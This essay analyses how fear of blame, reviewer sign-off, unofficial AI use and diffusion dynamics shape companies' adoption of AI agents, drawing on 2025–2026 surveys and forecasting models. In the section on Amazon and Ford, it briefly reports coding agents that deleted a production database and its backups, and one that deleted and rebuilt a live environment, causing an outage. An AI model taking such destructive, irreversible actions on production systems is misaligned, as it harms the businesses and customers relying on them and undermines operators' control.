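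Surveys suggest that few executives trust AI agents completely, but most would let them act on their own with safeguards. Lichtenberg (2025) reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes. In a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent that RCPmag (2026) covered, 98% would let agents change production systems by themselves under specific conditions, such as approval gates and a way to undo changes. However, Caylent's respondents were describing what they would accept, which carries no risk for them until an agent is live.

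Companies have probably loosened some limits since 2025, as models have improved. PYMNTS (2026) found that nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents meaningful authority, but that by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some. As users gain experience, they may also shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when they see trouble. In a February 2026 analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

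### The fall in August 2026

VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly asks readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents' changes go live on the strength of automated tests alone, with no human review. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the results for June, and later surveys repeated the question:

| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Allow this or are building towards it | Had an agent pass internal tests, then fail customers |
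|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The July and August figures for release without review cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents, but the June figure may include others. The 61% in the last column covers only organisations that test agents before release, so it doesn't show that agents got worse.

The drop from 75% to 56% is about three times the standard error for random samples of this size, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the samples were not random. Plumb (2026) notes in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that each survey drew a separate, self-selected group. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This increase cannot explain the drop, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in July,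 at 88%, so a larger share of them should have raised the total. Their own figure fell to 61% in August.

Other differences between the samples may matter more. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their tools that quickly, so the August respondents may have come from a different kind of company. The direction of the change in attitudes is believable, but its size is uncertain. If the 59% is right, a flaw in OpenAI's tools could also let the same bad changes through at many companies at once, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted many companies.

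If companies did become more cautious, failures by their own agents may not be the reason. According to thenote.app's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, a summary of VentureBeat's July report, organisations whose agents had failed customers trusted automated tests less than others did, yet were moving faster to give agents autonomy. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) describes the same pattern. Managers who mainly feared being blamed for a second failure should have moved more slowly. One likely explanation is that the heaviest users of agents have both more failures and more reason to remove human checks, which take up staff time. Some of their managers may also have found that the first failure did them no lasting harm.

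### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Many of the technology executives in IBM's June 2026 study were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The executives in the study reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, where an incident was any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. They rated 17% of the incidents as severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. This is about nine severe incidents per company, and about three of those exposed data or breached security.

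IBM found that companies with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and deployed 16 times as many agents. That works out to about a twentieth as many incidents per agent. Better controls alone are unlikely to produce so large a difference. Companies with thousands of agents may use most of them for simple tasks, or notice a smaller share of the agents' mistakes.

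In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior executives in the past year. Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026) reports that only 40% of the organisations where this happened changed their AI governance afterwards. He notes that the others may have retrained staff or fixed the software instead.

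Many technology chiefs expect to take the blame when an AI agent makes an error. *CIOs Carry the Blame for AI Failure* (2026), a survey published by the communications company 8x8, asked 2,501 CIOs and chief technology officers whom they hold accountable for such errors. Of those surveyed, 52% named the CIO, 16% the head of customer service, and 6% legal or compliance. TechRadar reports that in the British part of the survey, personal accountability was more common at larger companies.

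*AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, a Korean news report by 최 (2026), gives a much lower figure from IBM's October survey, which the same polling company conducted. Only 17% of the 3,221 respondents, who held various executive posts, said the CIO or chief technology officer should be responsible when an agent causes a bad outcome, though this was again the most common answer. The questions and the available answers differed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, technology chiefs may expect more blame than their colleagues would give them. If so, they will be more cautious than their real career risk justifies.

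Legal and compliance departments were among those that most often resisted AI in the Stanford study. If few people would hold them responsible for an agent's mistakes, as the 6% figure suggests, fear of that blame is a weak explanation for their resistance. Lawyers might disagree with CIOs, though, about who would take the blame.

When adoption moves faster than governance, 56% of IBM's October respondents said they continue within set risk limits, while 33% said they wait until governance is ready. Fear of failure therefore seems to restrict agents more often than it stops them. None of these surveys shows how often companies demote or dismiss people over an agent's mistake. Contracts and insurance can shift a financial loss to another party without protecting the job of the person who approved the agent.

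### An outage at Amazon and quality checks at Ford

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to intervene. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. Reports of such incidents usually explain what the agent did but include little about what happened to the people responsible for it. Accounts of an outage at Amazon and a reversal at Ford include more about those people.

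In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, fix a problem in a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that the agent's fix was to delete and rebuild the system's environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such a change normally requires.

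Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error." It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. This is partly convincing, because a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an experienced engineer might not have chosen to, and Amazon had a commercial reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production. This lets a second person stop a bad change, but it also means that two people share the blame if one gets through.

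Ford's case involved automated inspection rather than an agent, but the consequences for people are clearer. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Ford spent years moving vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who had done that work. The results disappointed the company, and by June 2026 it had put 350 experienced engineers on quality, some of them former employees.

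Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, publicly admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. He still held that position when he said so. Mistakes are much easier to admit once results have improved, and Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a well-known study of new-car quality that same week. The engineers had lost their jobs because of a decision they had probably not made.

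Amazon's official explanation concerned an engineer's permissions, and the engineers at Ford lost their jobs before anyone admitted a mistake. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but if it is common, executives who set AI policy face less career risk than they claim in surveys, and the people who work beside the systems face more.

### What a human signature is worth

Companies often respond to unreliable agents by requiring a person to approve the agents' actions. Whether this prevents errors depends on how much time the reviewer has for each decision, how much they know, and how free they are to refuse.

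Suppose the insurer's agent proposes 2,400 payments a day, of which 24 are wrong. An employee who has to approve all of them in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. She might catch 10% of the errors, which is two or three a day. If she instead spent five minutes on each of the 96 payments the agent rated least certain, and those included half of the errors, she could catch 80% of that half, which is nine or ten a day.

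The second arrangement stops about four times as many errors, but it lets 2,304 payments go out each day without anyone's approval. When one of them turns out to be fraudulent, the head of claims has no signature to show the board. The first arrangement is therefore easier to defend, though it is worse for the firm and unfair to the employee, who takes responsibility for decisions she had no time to consider.

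Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second AI model score how much confidence each answer deserves. Experts review the low-scoring answers, and people also check a random sample of the rest, which can reveal mistakes that both models were confident about. A company can also test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch, but it has no reason to do this if it only wants their signatures.

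How a company describes an agent can also affect how well people review its work. BCG researchers gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document containing several errors. They told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and a third that a named AI "employee" had. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that the third group found fewer of the errors, took less responsibility for mistakes, blamed the AI more, and was more likely to ask a colleague to review the document.

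The document was identical, so the agent's reliability cannot explain the difference. Adding a second reviewer might not help if each reviewer expects the other to find the errors. Participants in the AI employee group were no more willing to adopt AI and were more worried about being replaced. BCG also found that nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee, so the practice is common enough to matter. But participants risked nothing by missing an error, and a manager accountable for a $50,000 payment might check more carefully, whatever the company calls its software.

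### Blaming the person nearest the machine

A reviewer who blames the AI for a serious failure may still be held responsible for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

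One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on the serious errors they made. Elish argues that automation can leave people responsible for a failure while taking away the practice and information they need to prevent it, though she does not claim that they are always innocent. The insurer's employee with 12 seconds per payment is in this position, unlike a reviewer with enough time and the authority to refuse.

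For a paper published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to assess a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI system's advice had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment. When it recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment.

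In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues, participants judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were not clearly more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed than when the radiologist had used no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled the AI.

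Together, these results give a worried professional a reason to agree with the AI, especially when it recommends something conventional or warns of danger. Overruling the AI leaves a record that looks damning if the AI was right. This weakens sign-off as a check, because sign-off is meant to add the reviewer's independent judgement. A company could reduce the problem by recording the agent's error rate beside each recommendation, so that anyone judging the reviewer later can see how often the agent was wrong.

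The mock jurors read short descriptions and did not deliberate, and managers answer to employers far more often than to courts. Employers may also judge differently. The freelancers in Almog's experiment followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, because they feared seeming unsure of themselves. The mock jurors, by contrast, knew that the AI had been right. A reviewer may therefore look weak for following an agent on an ordinary day, but reckless for having ignored it after an accident.

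### Silent errors and unofficial use

Companies match their caution to an agent's measured reliability most closely when they can test its work quickly and cheaply. Coding agents are the clearest case, because engineers can compile the code and run tests on it before release. Pan and colleagues also found teams that released agents to their own employees first, since mistakes there do less harm and experts can correct them. But mistakes by an agent that handles insurance may become apparent only months later, through financial losses or delays in patients' treatment. Companies have much less to measure in such cases, and the visibility of a failure can matter more to them than its likelihood.

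A refund agent that insults a customer may be in the news by evening. One that overpays 2,000 customers a day by 50 cents each loses $365,000 a year, and those customers are unlikely to complain. A manager concerned with blame would put more effort into preventing insults, while a firm concerned with its own losses would look for overpayments at least as hard as it looks for insults.

Companies seem to watch more closely for agents that stop working than for agents that give wrong answers. *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, an article based on VentureBeat's surveys, reports that only 23% of enterprises run real-time quality checks on the answers of live agents, while another 51% monitor system health. A system can be healthy in this sense even if all its answers are wrong. Companies may skip real-time quality checks because judging answers takes more work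 than checking that a server is running, and some may review a sample later instead.

Ignorance of the problem is a less likely reason, at least among technical staff. In VentureBeat's May survey of 132 technology leaders, reported in The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models*, 24% cited false information that spreads unnoticed from one step to the next as an obstacle to using agents more widely. Chief executives may know less about it. *We’re adopting AI faster than we trust it* (Welsh, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,500 people by the software-testing company Tricentis, in which 81% of chief executives trusted AI-driven software delivery, compared with 50% of the directors responsible for quality. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026), an engineer describes a conference talk that made a series of AI coding projects sound like a triumph. The speaker's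 colleagues told the engineer that some teams were still cleaning up after the projects months later.

The number of failures a company reports is a poor guide to how reliable its agents are. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. Among organisations with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. These organisations may have had worse agents or used more of them, but careful companies probably also notice more problems and act on them. An executive whose board counts incidents could lower the count by fixing the agents or by monitoring them less.

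Unofficial use is a stricter test of whether companies restrict AI because it is unreliable or because managers fear blame. An insurer may allow its approved claims agent only five steps before a person checks its work, while a claims handler pastes the same claim into a personal AI account and copies out the answer. Nobody has tested that second tool on the insurer's claims, and nobody logs its mistakes. If companies restricted AI according to its measured reliability, they would worry at least as much about the untested tool. But no manager approved it, so the blame for a mistake falls mainly on the employee. The harm can still be large. Mills cites an IBM study in which security breaches involving unofficial AI cost $5.39 million on average, a figure that does not include the cost of wrong answers.

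Stricter rules for an approved agent can increase the total number of errors if they push employees toward unofficial tools. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims a week and gets 1% of them wrong, or ten claims. A new approval step halves the agent's error rate but is so slow that handlers take 300 of the claims to personal tools that are wrong 5% of the time. The approved agent now makes three or four errors a week, and the personal tools make 15. The insurer is making nearly twice as many errors as before, but the manager can report to the board that the approved agent's errors have fallen by almost two thirds.

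## What blame does to forecasts of how fast AI spreads

A claims handler who uses a personal AI account may not appear in her employer's answer to a survey, so even the present number of companies using AI is uncertain. The most frequent count comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, compared with 17.3% the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October by size of firm:

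| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The Bureau has since changed the question because an executive order now requires it to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new name seems to have confused few respondents, since 24.2% and 25.0% said yes in the first two surveys that used it. An earlier change is more likely to mislead forecasters. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to that version in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader question by February 2026. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a surge that came largely from the change in wording.

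*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded during one recent three-month period. The survey covers general business conditions, so interest in AI probably had little effect on who responded.

Britain's figures are higher. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Among those with at least 250 employees, it was 49%. The ONS counts any business that uses at least one of several listed AI technologies, and seeing the list may remind respondents of tools they would otherwise forget.

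Fewer companies use AI throughout the business. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, and 22% said they had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first approach." *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) cites another survey, in which nearly three quarters of senior executives had successfully scaled fewer than a quarter of their pilots.

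### Using AI and having agents do the work

Other published adoption figures range from almost none to almost all. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payments recorded by Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but it covers only businesses in Ramp's sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software about agents that need no human oversight.

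| Source and period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | The respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | The business paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| US Census, September–October 2026 | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
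| Gartner, May–June 2025 | The respondent is considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
| ONS, June 2026 | The business has at least ten employees and uses AI extensively | About 3.5% |

The last figure is 10% of 35%, since only a tenth of the British businesses using AI said they used it extensively.

Some of the difference between the estimates comes from who answers the surveys. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most of the firms in the Census survey are small. The rest comes from what counts as adoption. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 articles, separates a firm's formal commitment to AI from how often and how intensively employees use it. A company of 400 people counts as using AI even if only one person in marketing drafts an advertisement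 with a chatbot. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 57% of the American firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks.

The share of work that agents do by themselves is much smaller, because it is the product of several fractions:

share of work done by agents = share of firms using AI × share of their functions that use it × share of tasks in those functions × share of those tasks that agents finish alone

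With invented values of 40%, 25%, 20% and 25% for the four fractions, agents do 0.5% of the work. If each fraction doubles, agents do 8% of the work, sixteen times as much, but the headline figure, the share of firms using AI, only doubles to 80%. A forecaster who watches only the headline figure could therefore miss most of the change. Fear of blame probably affects the last fraction most.

Companies had little autonomous AI to measure a year ago. Dev Rishi, an executive at the security company Rubrik, met executives from 180 companies in 2025. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that he found half of the companies experimenting, a quarter moving prototypes into production, 13% scaling agents, and none with what he called autonomous AI. Rishi considered security and governance the main obstacle, and Rubrik sells help with both.

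Large companies have the biggest buying committees and, as the table of firm sizes shows, use AI the most. This is not evidence that committees and fear of blame don't slow adoption, because a large company also has more places where somebody might use AI. About 21% of firms with five to nine employees use it. If a larger firm consisted of ten such teams, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one used AI would be 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. Only 41% of firms with at least 250 employees actually use it. But teams in one firm do not decide independently, and whoever fills in the form may not know what every team does, so the gap does not prove that committees slow adoption in large firms.

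### A late start and a steep middle

Forecasters often describe the spread of a product with a model that Frank Bass, a marketing professor, published in 1969. The studies of outsourcing after Kodak's contract used versions of it. If F is the share of firms that have adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is how fast the share grows per year. As in the outsourcing studies, one term (p) stands for adoption that does not depend on other firms and the other (q) for imitation. As long as q is larger than p, adoption is fastest after

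ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) years

In 1990 Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found that p averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38 in earlier studies, mostly of consumer goods. With those values, adoption peaks after 6.2 years, at 11 percentage points a year. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, the peak comes later, after 7.7 years, but adoption then is faster, at 13 percentage points a year.

| Years since launch | Adopted if p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 | Adopted if p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 |
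|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 19% |
| 8 | 65% | 53% |
| 10 | 81% | 76% |
| 14 | 96% | 96% |

Fear of blame could shift adoption from the pattern in the middle column to the one in the right-hand column. Managers who dread failing alone are less willing to go first, which lowers p. Once competitors have bought the product, following them is safer for these managers than holding out, which raises q. The late start is more certain than the faster growth afterward. If fear lowers p to 0.01 but leaves q at 0.38, the peak comes after 9.3 years, without the steeper rise from a higher q that would make up for the delay.

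This pattern can mislead anyone forecasting from early data. In the right-hand column, 3.4% of firms have adopted after two years, and the share is growing by 2.6 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 19% by year eight, but the model gives 53%. A forecaster who assumed steady growth might conclude that institutions had permanently slowed the technology, when they were about to start speeding it up.

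A straight line through the rise in the Census figures, from 17.3% to 24.6%, reaches half of American employers in late 2029. A pure imitation curve (p = 0) fits the same rise with q at about 0.5 and reaches half around the end of 2028. The two dates are less than a year apart and, as with outsourcing, we can't tell from either fit why firms adopt. The equation also treats adoption as permanent, but most of the companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn at least one customer-facing agent.

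### When nobody starts

The Bass model leaves out how much each firm has to gain. A threshold model, of the kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, allows for it. In an invented industry, firms' benefits from an agent are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Managers fear failing alone, so a firm adopts only when its benefit exceeds

c × (1 − s)

where s is the share of firms that have already adopted and c is the strength of the fear. If nobody has adopted, the benefit has to exceed c. Once half have, it only has to exceed half of c.

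Suppose c is 8. In the first round, the 20% of firms with benefits above 8 adopt. That lowers the threshold to 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, so adoption rises to 36%, then 49%, then 59%. In general, the share of firms that still haven't adopted after n rounds is (c/10)ⁿ.

| Strength of fear (c) | Adopted after one round | Rounds until half have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 |
| 8 | 20% | 4 |
| 9.5 | 5% | 14 |
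| 10 or more | 0% | Never |

If a round is an annual budget, the difference between 5 and 8 is three years. But going from 9.5 to 10 determines whether the agent spreads through the industry at all, even though practically every firm would gain from it. No survey of executives' worries is precise enough to tell 9.5 from 10, so near that point a forecast can be badly wrong about adoption even if it describes the industry's managers almost perfectly.

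Now suppose that managers are also penalized for lagging behind, and that this lowers the threshold by 4 × s. With c at 9.5, adoption rises slowly to just under 50% over five rounds, then reaches 72% and 100% in the next two. Half the industry has adopted after six rounds instead of 14. But with c at 10, still no firm adopts, because there are no adopters to lag behind. Pressure that does not depend on competitors can start the process. If boards demanded AI regardless of what competitors did, and this lowered every firm's threshold by 1, then a tenth of the industry would adopt in each round, even with c at 10 and no penalty for lagging.

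So far every firm's benefit has been positive or zero, so universal adoption harms nobody. Suppose instead that benefits range from −2 to 8, so that a fifth of firms would lose by adopting, and that c is 5. Without a penalty for lagging, adoption stops at 60%, even though 80% of firms would gain from it. With the penalty, adoption reaches 100% after four rounds, which looks like complete success in the statistics even though a fifth of firms are losing money on their agents. Boards have been pressing harder for results since 2023, so the penalty for lagging has probably grown. If so, the same rise in adoption is now weaker evidence that adopters benefit.

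These results depend heavily on how benefits are distributed. If they are spread evenly across firms and there is no penalty for lagging, the first round of adoption is the largest, whereas adoption in the Bass model starts slowly. If most firms had moderate benefits and few had very large ones, adoption would begin more slowly and could stall partway.

### What forecasters assume about institutions

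The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than software. In slides on the essay, which share its title, Narayanan distinguishes four stages of this process, which are invention (a large language model, for example), innovation (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps with the editor) and adaptation, when habits and institutions change around the technology. Improving a model advances the first stage but does not by itself speed up the last.

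Their forecast assumes that companies and regulators will keep their power to delay AI and will use it enough to hold adoption near its historical pace. Fear of blame would be one reason for that pace, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Narayanan has also said that adoption doesn't seem to be getting faster, since many people who use AI use it for only about an hour of the working week. Yotzov and colleagues found a similar figure among executives, who averaged 1.5 hours.

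In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to misreadings, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers had moved toward their view after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5, because they did not think a single product should change anyone's opinion about the path of AI. This fits their thesis, which is mostly about institutions. Only data on how companies use AI could refute their adoption forecast, so the rapid progress of models since then does not. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they understate AI's impact without realizing it.

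The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It defines this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather work with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group published the update in November after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

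This forecast depends on a few AI companies and very little on institutions in the rest of the economy. Those companies have strong reasons to adopt their own systems and can test much of the work by running it. An insurer's lawyers could reject every agent offered to them in 2027 without delaying a superhuman researcher, provided AI companies could still pay for their computers. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called for a pause, and that many sceptics of such short forecasts remain.

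Corporate caution could still bias this kind of forecast through revenue. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate how far AI is from automating all of a leading company's programming. One uses AI revenue, and the other uses the speed-up of coding inside AI companies. They prefer the coding measure. Revenue depends on what buying committees approve, so it could make AI look less capable than it is. But the error need not be large. If revenue triples every year and fear holds back half of all purchases, revenue reaches any given level seven to eight months later than it otherwise would.

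Businesses also forecast their own adoption, and they do it well over short periods. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of American firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers surveys from mid-December to early May, in which between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. In Kent Applied's table, actual use six months later ranged from 20.6% to 25.0%.

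A firm that expects to use AI by the summer usually knows how long its own approvals take, so these plans already allow for cautious managers. The totals may match partly because firms that adopted without planning to offset those whose plans were refused. Six months is also too short to reveal a tipping point like the one in the threshold model.

Executives' longer-term forecasts are modest. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. About nine in ten saw no effect on either over the previous three years. They were predicting for their own companies, with the committees already in place, and may be right about next year's budget without having special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

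Lifland and colleagues could be right about AI research in 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about insurance for years afterwards. Their main disagreement is whether very capable AI would remove what holds the insurer back. It could shorten co-invention by rewriting the old claims software and planning the retraining, but it could not sign the approval. If AI solved the insurer's other problems quickly, much of the remaining delay would come from people with the authority to refuse, and their decision would depend on whether refusing had become riskier for them than approving.

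### Brakes that have nothing to do with blame

Slow adoption has several other explanations, and a forecaster needs to know which is strongest because they would ease in different ways.

| Brake | What would ease it | How adoption would then change |
|---|---|---|
| Co-invention | New software, training and routines at each firm | Gradually, firm by firm |
| Unreliable agents | Better models or better tests | At many firms, soon after the improvement |
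| Regulation | A change in the law, or clearer guidance on it | Quickly, in one industry or country |
| Fear of blame | A respected precedent, or a penalty for lagging | Suddenly, perhaps with no change in the product |

Co-invention is the explanation with the longest record, and it accounted for the slow move away from mainframes better than obstruction did. An MIT Sloan article on Kristina McElheran's research suggests that inertia and adjustment costs may also be the biggest barriers to AI, as they were for the internet, word processors and double-entry bookkeeping. When a company changes one part of a system, it has to adjust the rest. An insurer whose AI agent settles claims in a minute gains little if its payments department still releases money once a week.

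Reliability is harder to separate from blame, because someone can be blamed each time an agent fails. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that answers 90% of claims correctly on average may get the same claim right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Even someone who owns the firm they run would hesitate to use that agent. If better reliability alone led companies to rapidly expand what they let agents do, fear of blame would explain little of their earlier caution.

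In the ONS's June 2026 survey, regulatory issues were among the less common reasons British businesses gave for delaying or preventing their use of AI. Lack of expertise was among the most common, cited by around 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected between 7% and 14% of businesses, depending on their size, and about 41% of those with at least ten employees reported no barrier. This evidence favours co-invention, since a firm needs expertise to reorganise its work. But the ONS does not discuss fear of blame as a barrier, and a manager who worried about his job could truthfully answer that the firm lacked expertise. The figures are also averages across all industries, and regulation matters more in banks and hospitals.

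How much fear of blame delays adoption depends on whether other work can continue in the meantime. Suppose the insurer needs 18 months to rebuild its claims process, and its managers spend six months waiting for a competitor to go first. If the rebuilding continues during the wait, removing the fear saves no time. If the rebuilding starts only after approval, removing the fear saves six of the 24 months. And if nobody will pay for the rebuilding until a competitor has shown results, a small amount of fear can hold up a large amount of work. A forecast that applies the same "institutional delay" to every company will be wrong by a different amount in each case.

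On this evidence, co-invention is probably the main reason so few firms use AI extensively, and fear of blame matters more for who adopts first and what agents are allowed to do unsupervised. That judgement rests on surveys that measure expertise and cost far more carefully than career risk.

### New firms without cautious committees

Established firms' caution matters less if new firms can take their customers. A start-up insurer could begin with AI agents handling every claim. It would have no old software to replace and no department that would lose authority to the agents, and its founders would approve their own purchases. If it were cheaper and faster, customers would switch to it, and AI would spread through the industry even if existing insurers stayed cautious.

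Some current data fit this argument. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms and at more productive ones. In the Census figures, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to 19, part of what Bonney and colleagues call a J-shaped pattern. In Britain, large businesses are far more likely than very small ones to use AI, but no more likely to use it extensively. Among British businesses with fewer than ten employees, 28% use AI, and 17% of those users do so extensively, which is nearly 5% of all businesses that size. Among those with 250 or more employees, 49% use AI, and 9% of those users do so extensively, which is a little over 4% of all businesses that size.

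However, small firms are not necessarily new, and a three-person design agency can use AI for most of its work if three people change their habits. Large firms were also much more likely to say they didn't know how extensively they used AI. The age difference that Yotzov and colleagues report is better evidence, but young firms also tend to have younger staff and newer software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of not having a cautious committee.

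Replacing incumbents takes time even when the new firm is better. An entrant that starts with 0.5% of a market of constant size needs more than seven years to reach 10% if it grows by half each year, and a little over four if it doubles each year. A new insurer also has to obtain a licence and hold enough capital to pay claims, and both requirements exist for reasons unrelated to protecting managers. The start-up's own investors might also grow cautious once the company had something to lose.

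New firms can get around corporate fear of blame much more easily when they sell to consumers than when they sell to other businesses. A new insurer selling to households doesn't need approval from its customers' corporate committees. A start-up selling claims handling to existing insurers must satisfy the same security chief, lawyers and procurement manager as any other vendor, and has the disadvantage of being unknown.

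New firms could have a larger effect by changing how incumbents behave. In the threshold model, no firm adopts when c is 10 without newcomers. If fearless newcomers make up 5% of the industry and adopt from the beginning, half of the incumbents follow after 14 rounds, or after four rounds if newcomers make up 20%. In this calculation, the newcomers take no customers and affect incumbents only by giving nervous managers an example to cite.

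That assumes a board will accept a start-up as a precedent. A bank's directors could decide that a lender with 50 employees and no branches proves nothing about their bank. Other large banks did not immediately follow Capital One when it moved early to Amazon's cloud. The directors would find it harder to dismiss losing customers to the start-up.

### Data that would isolate the effect of blame

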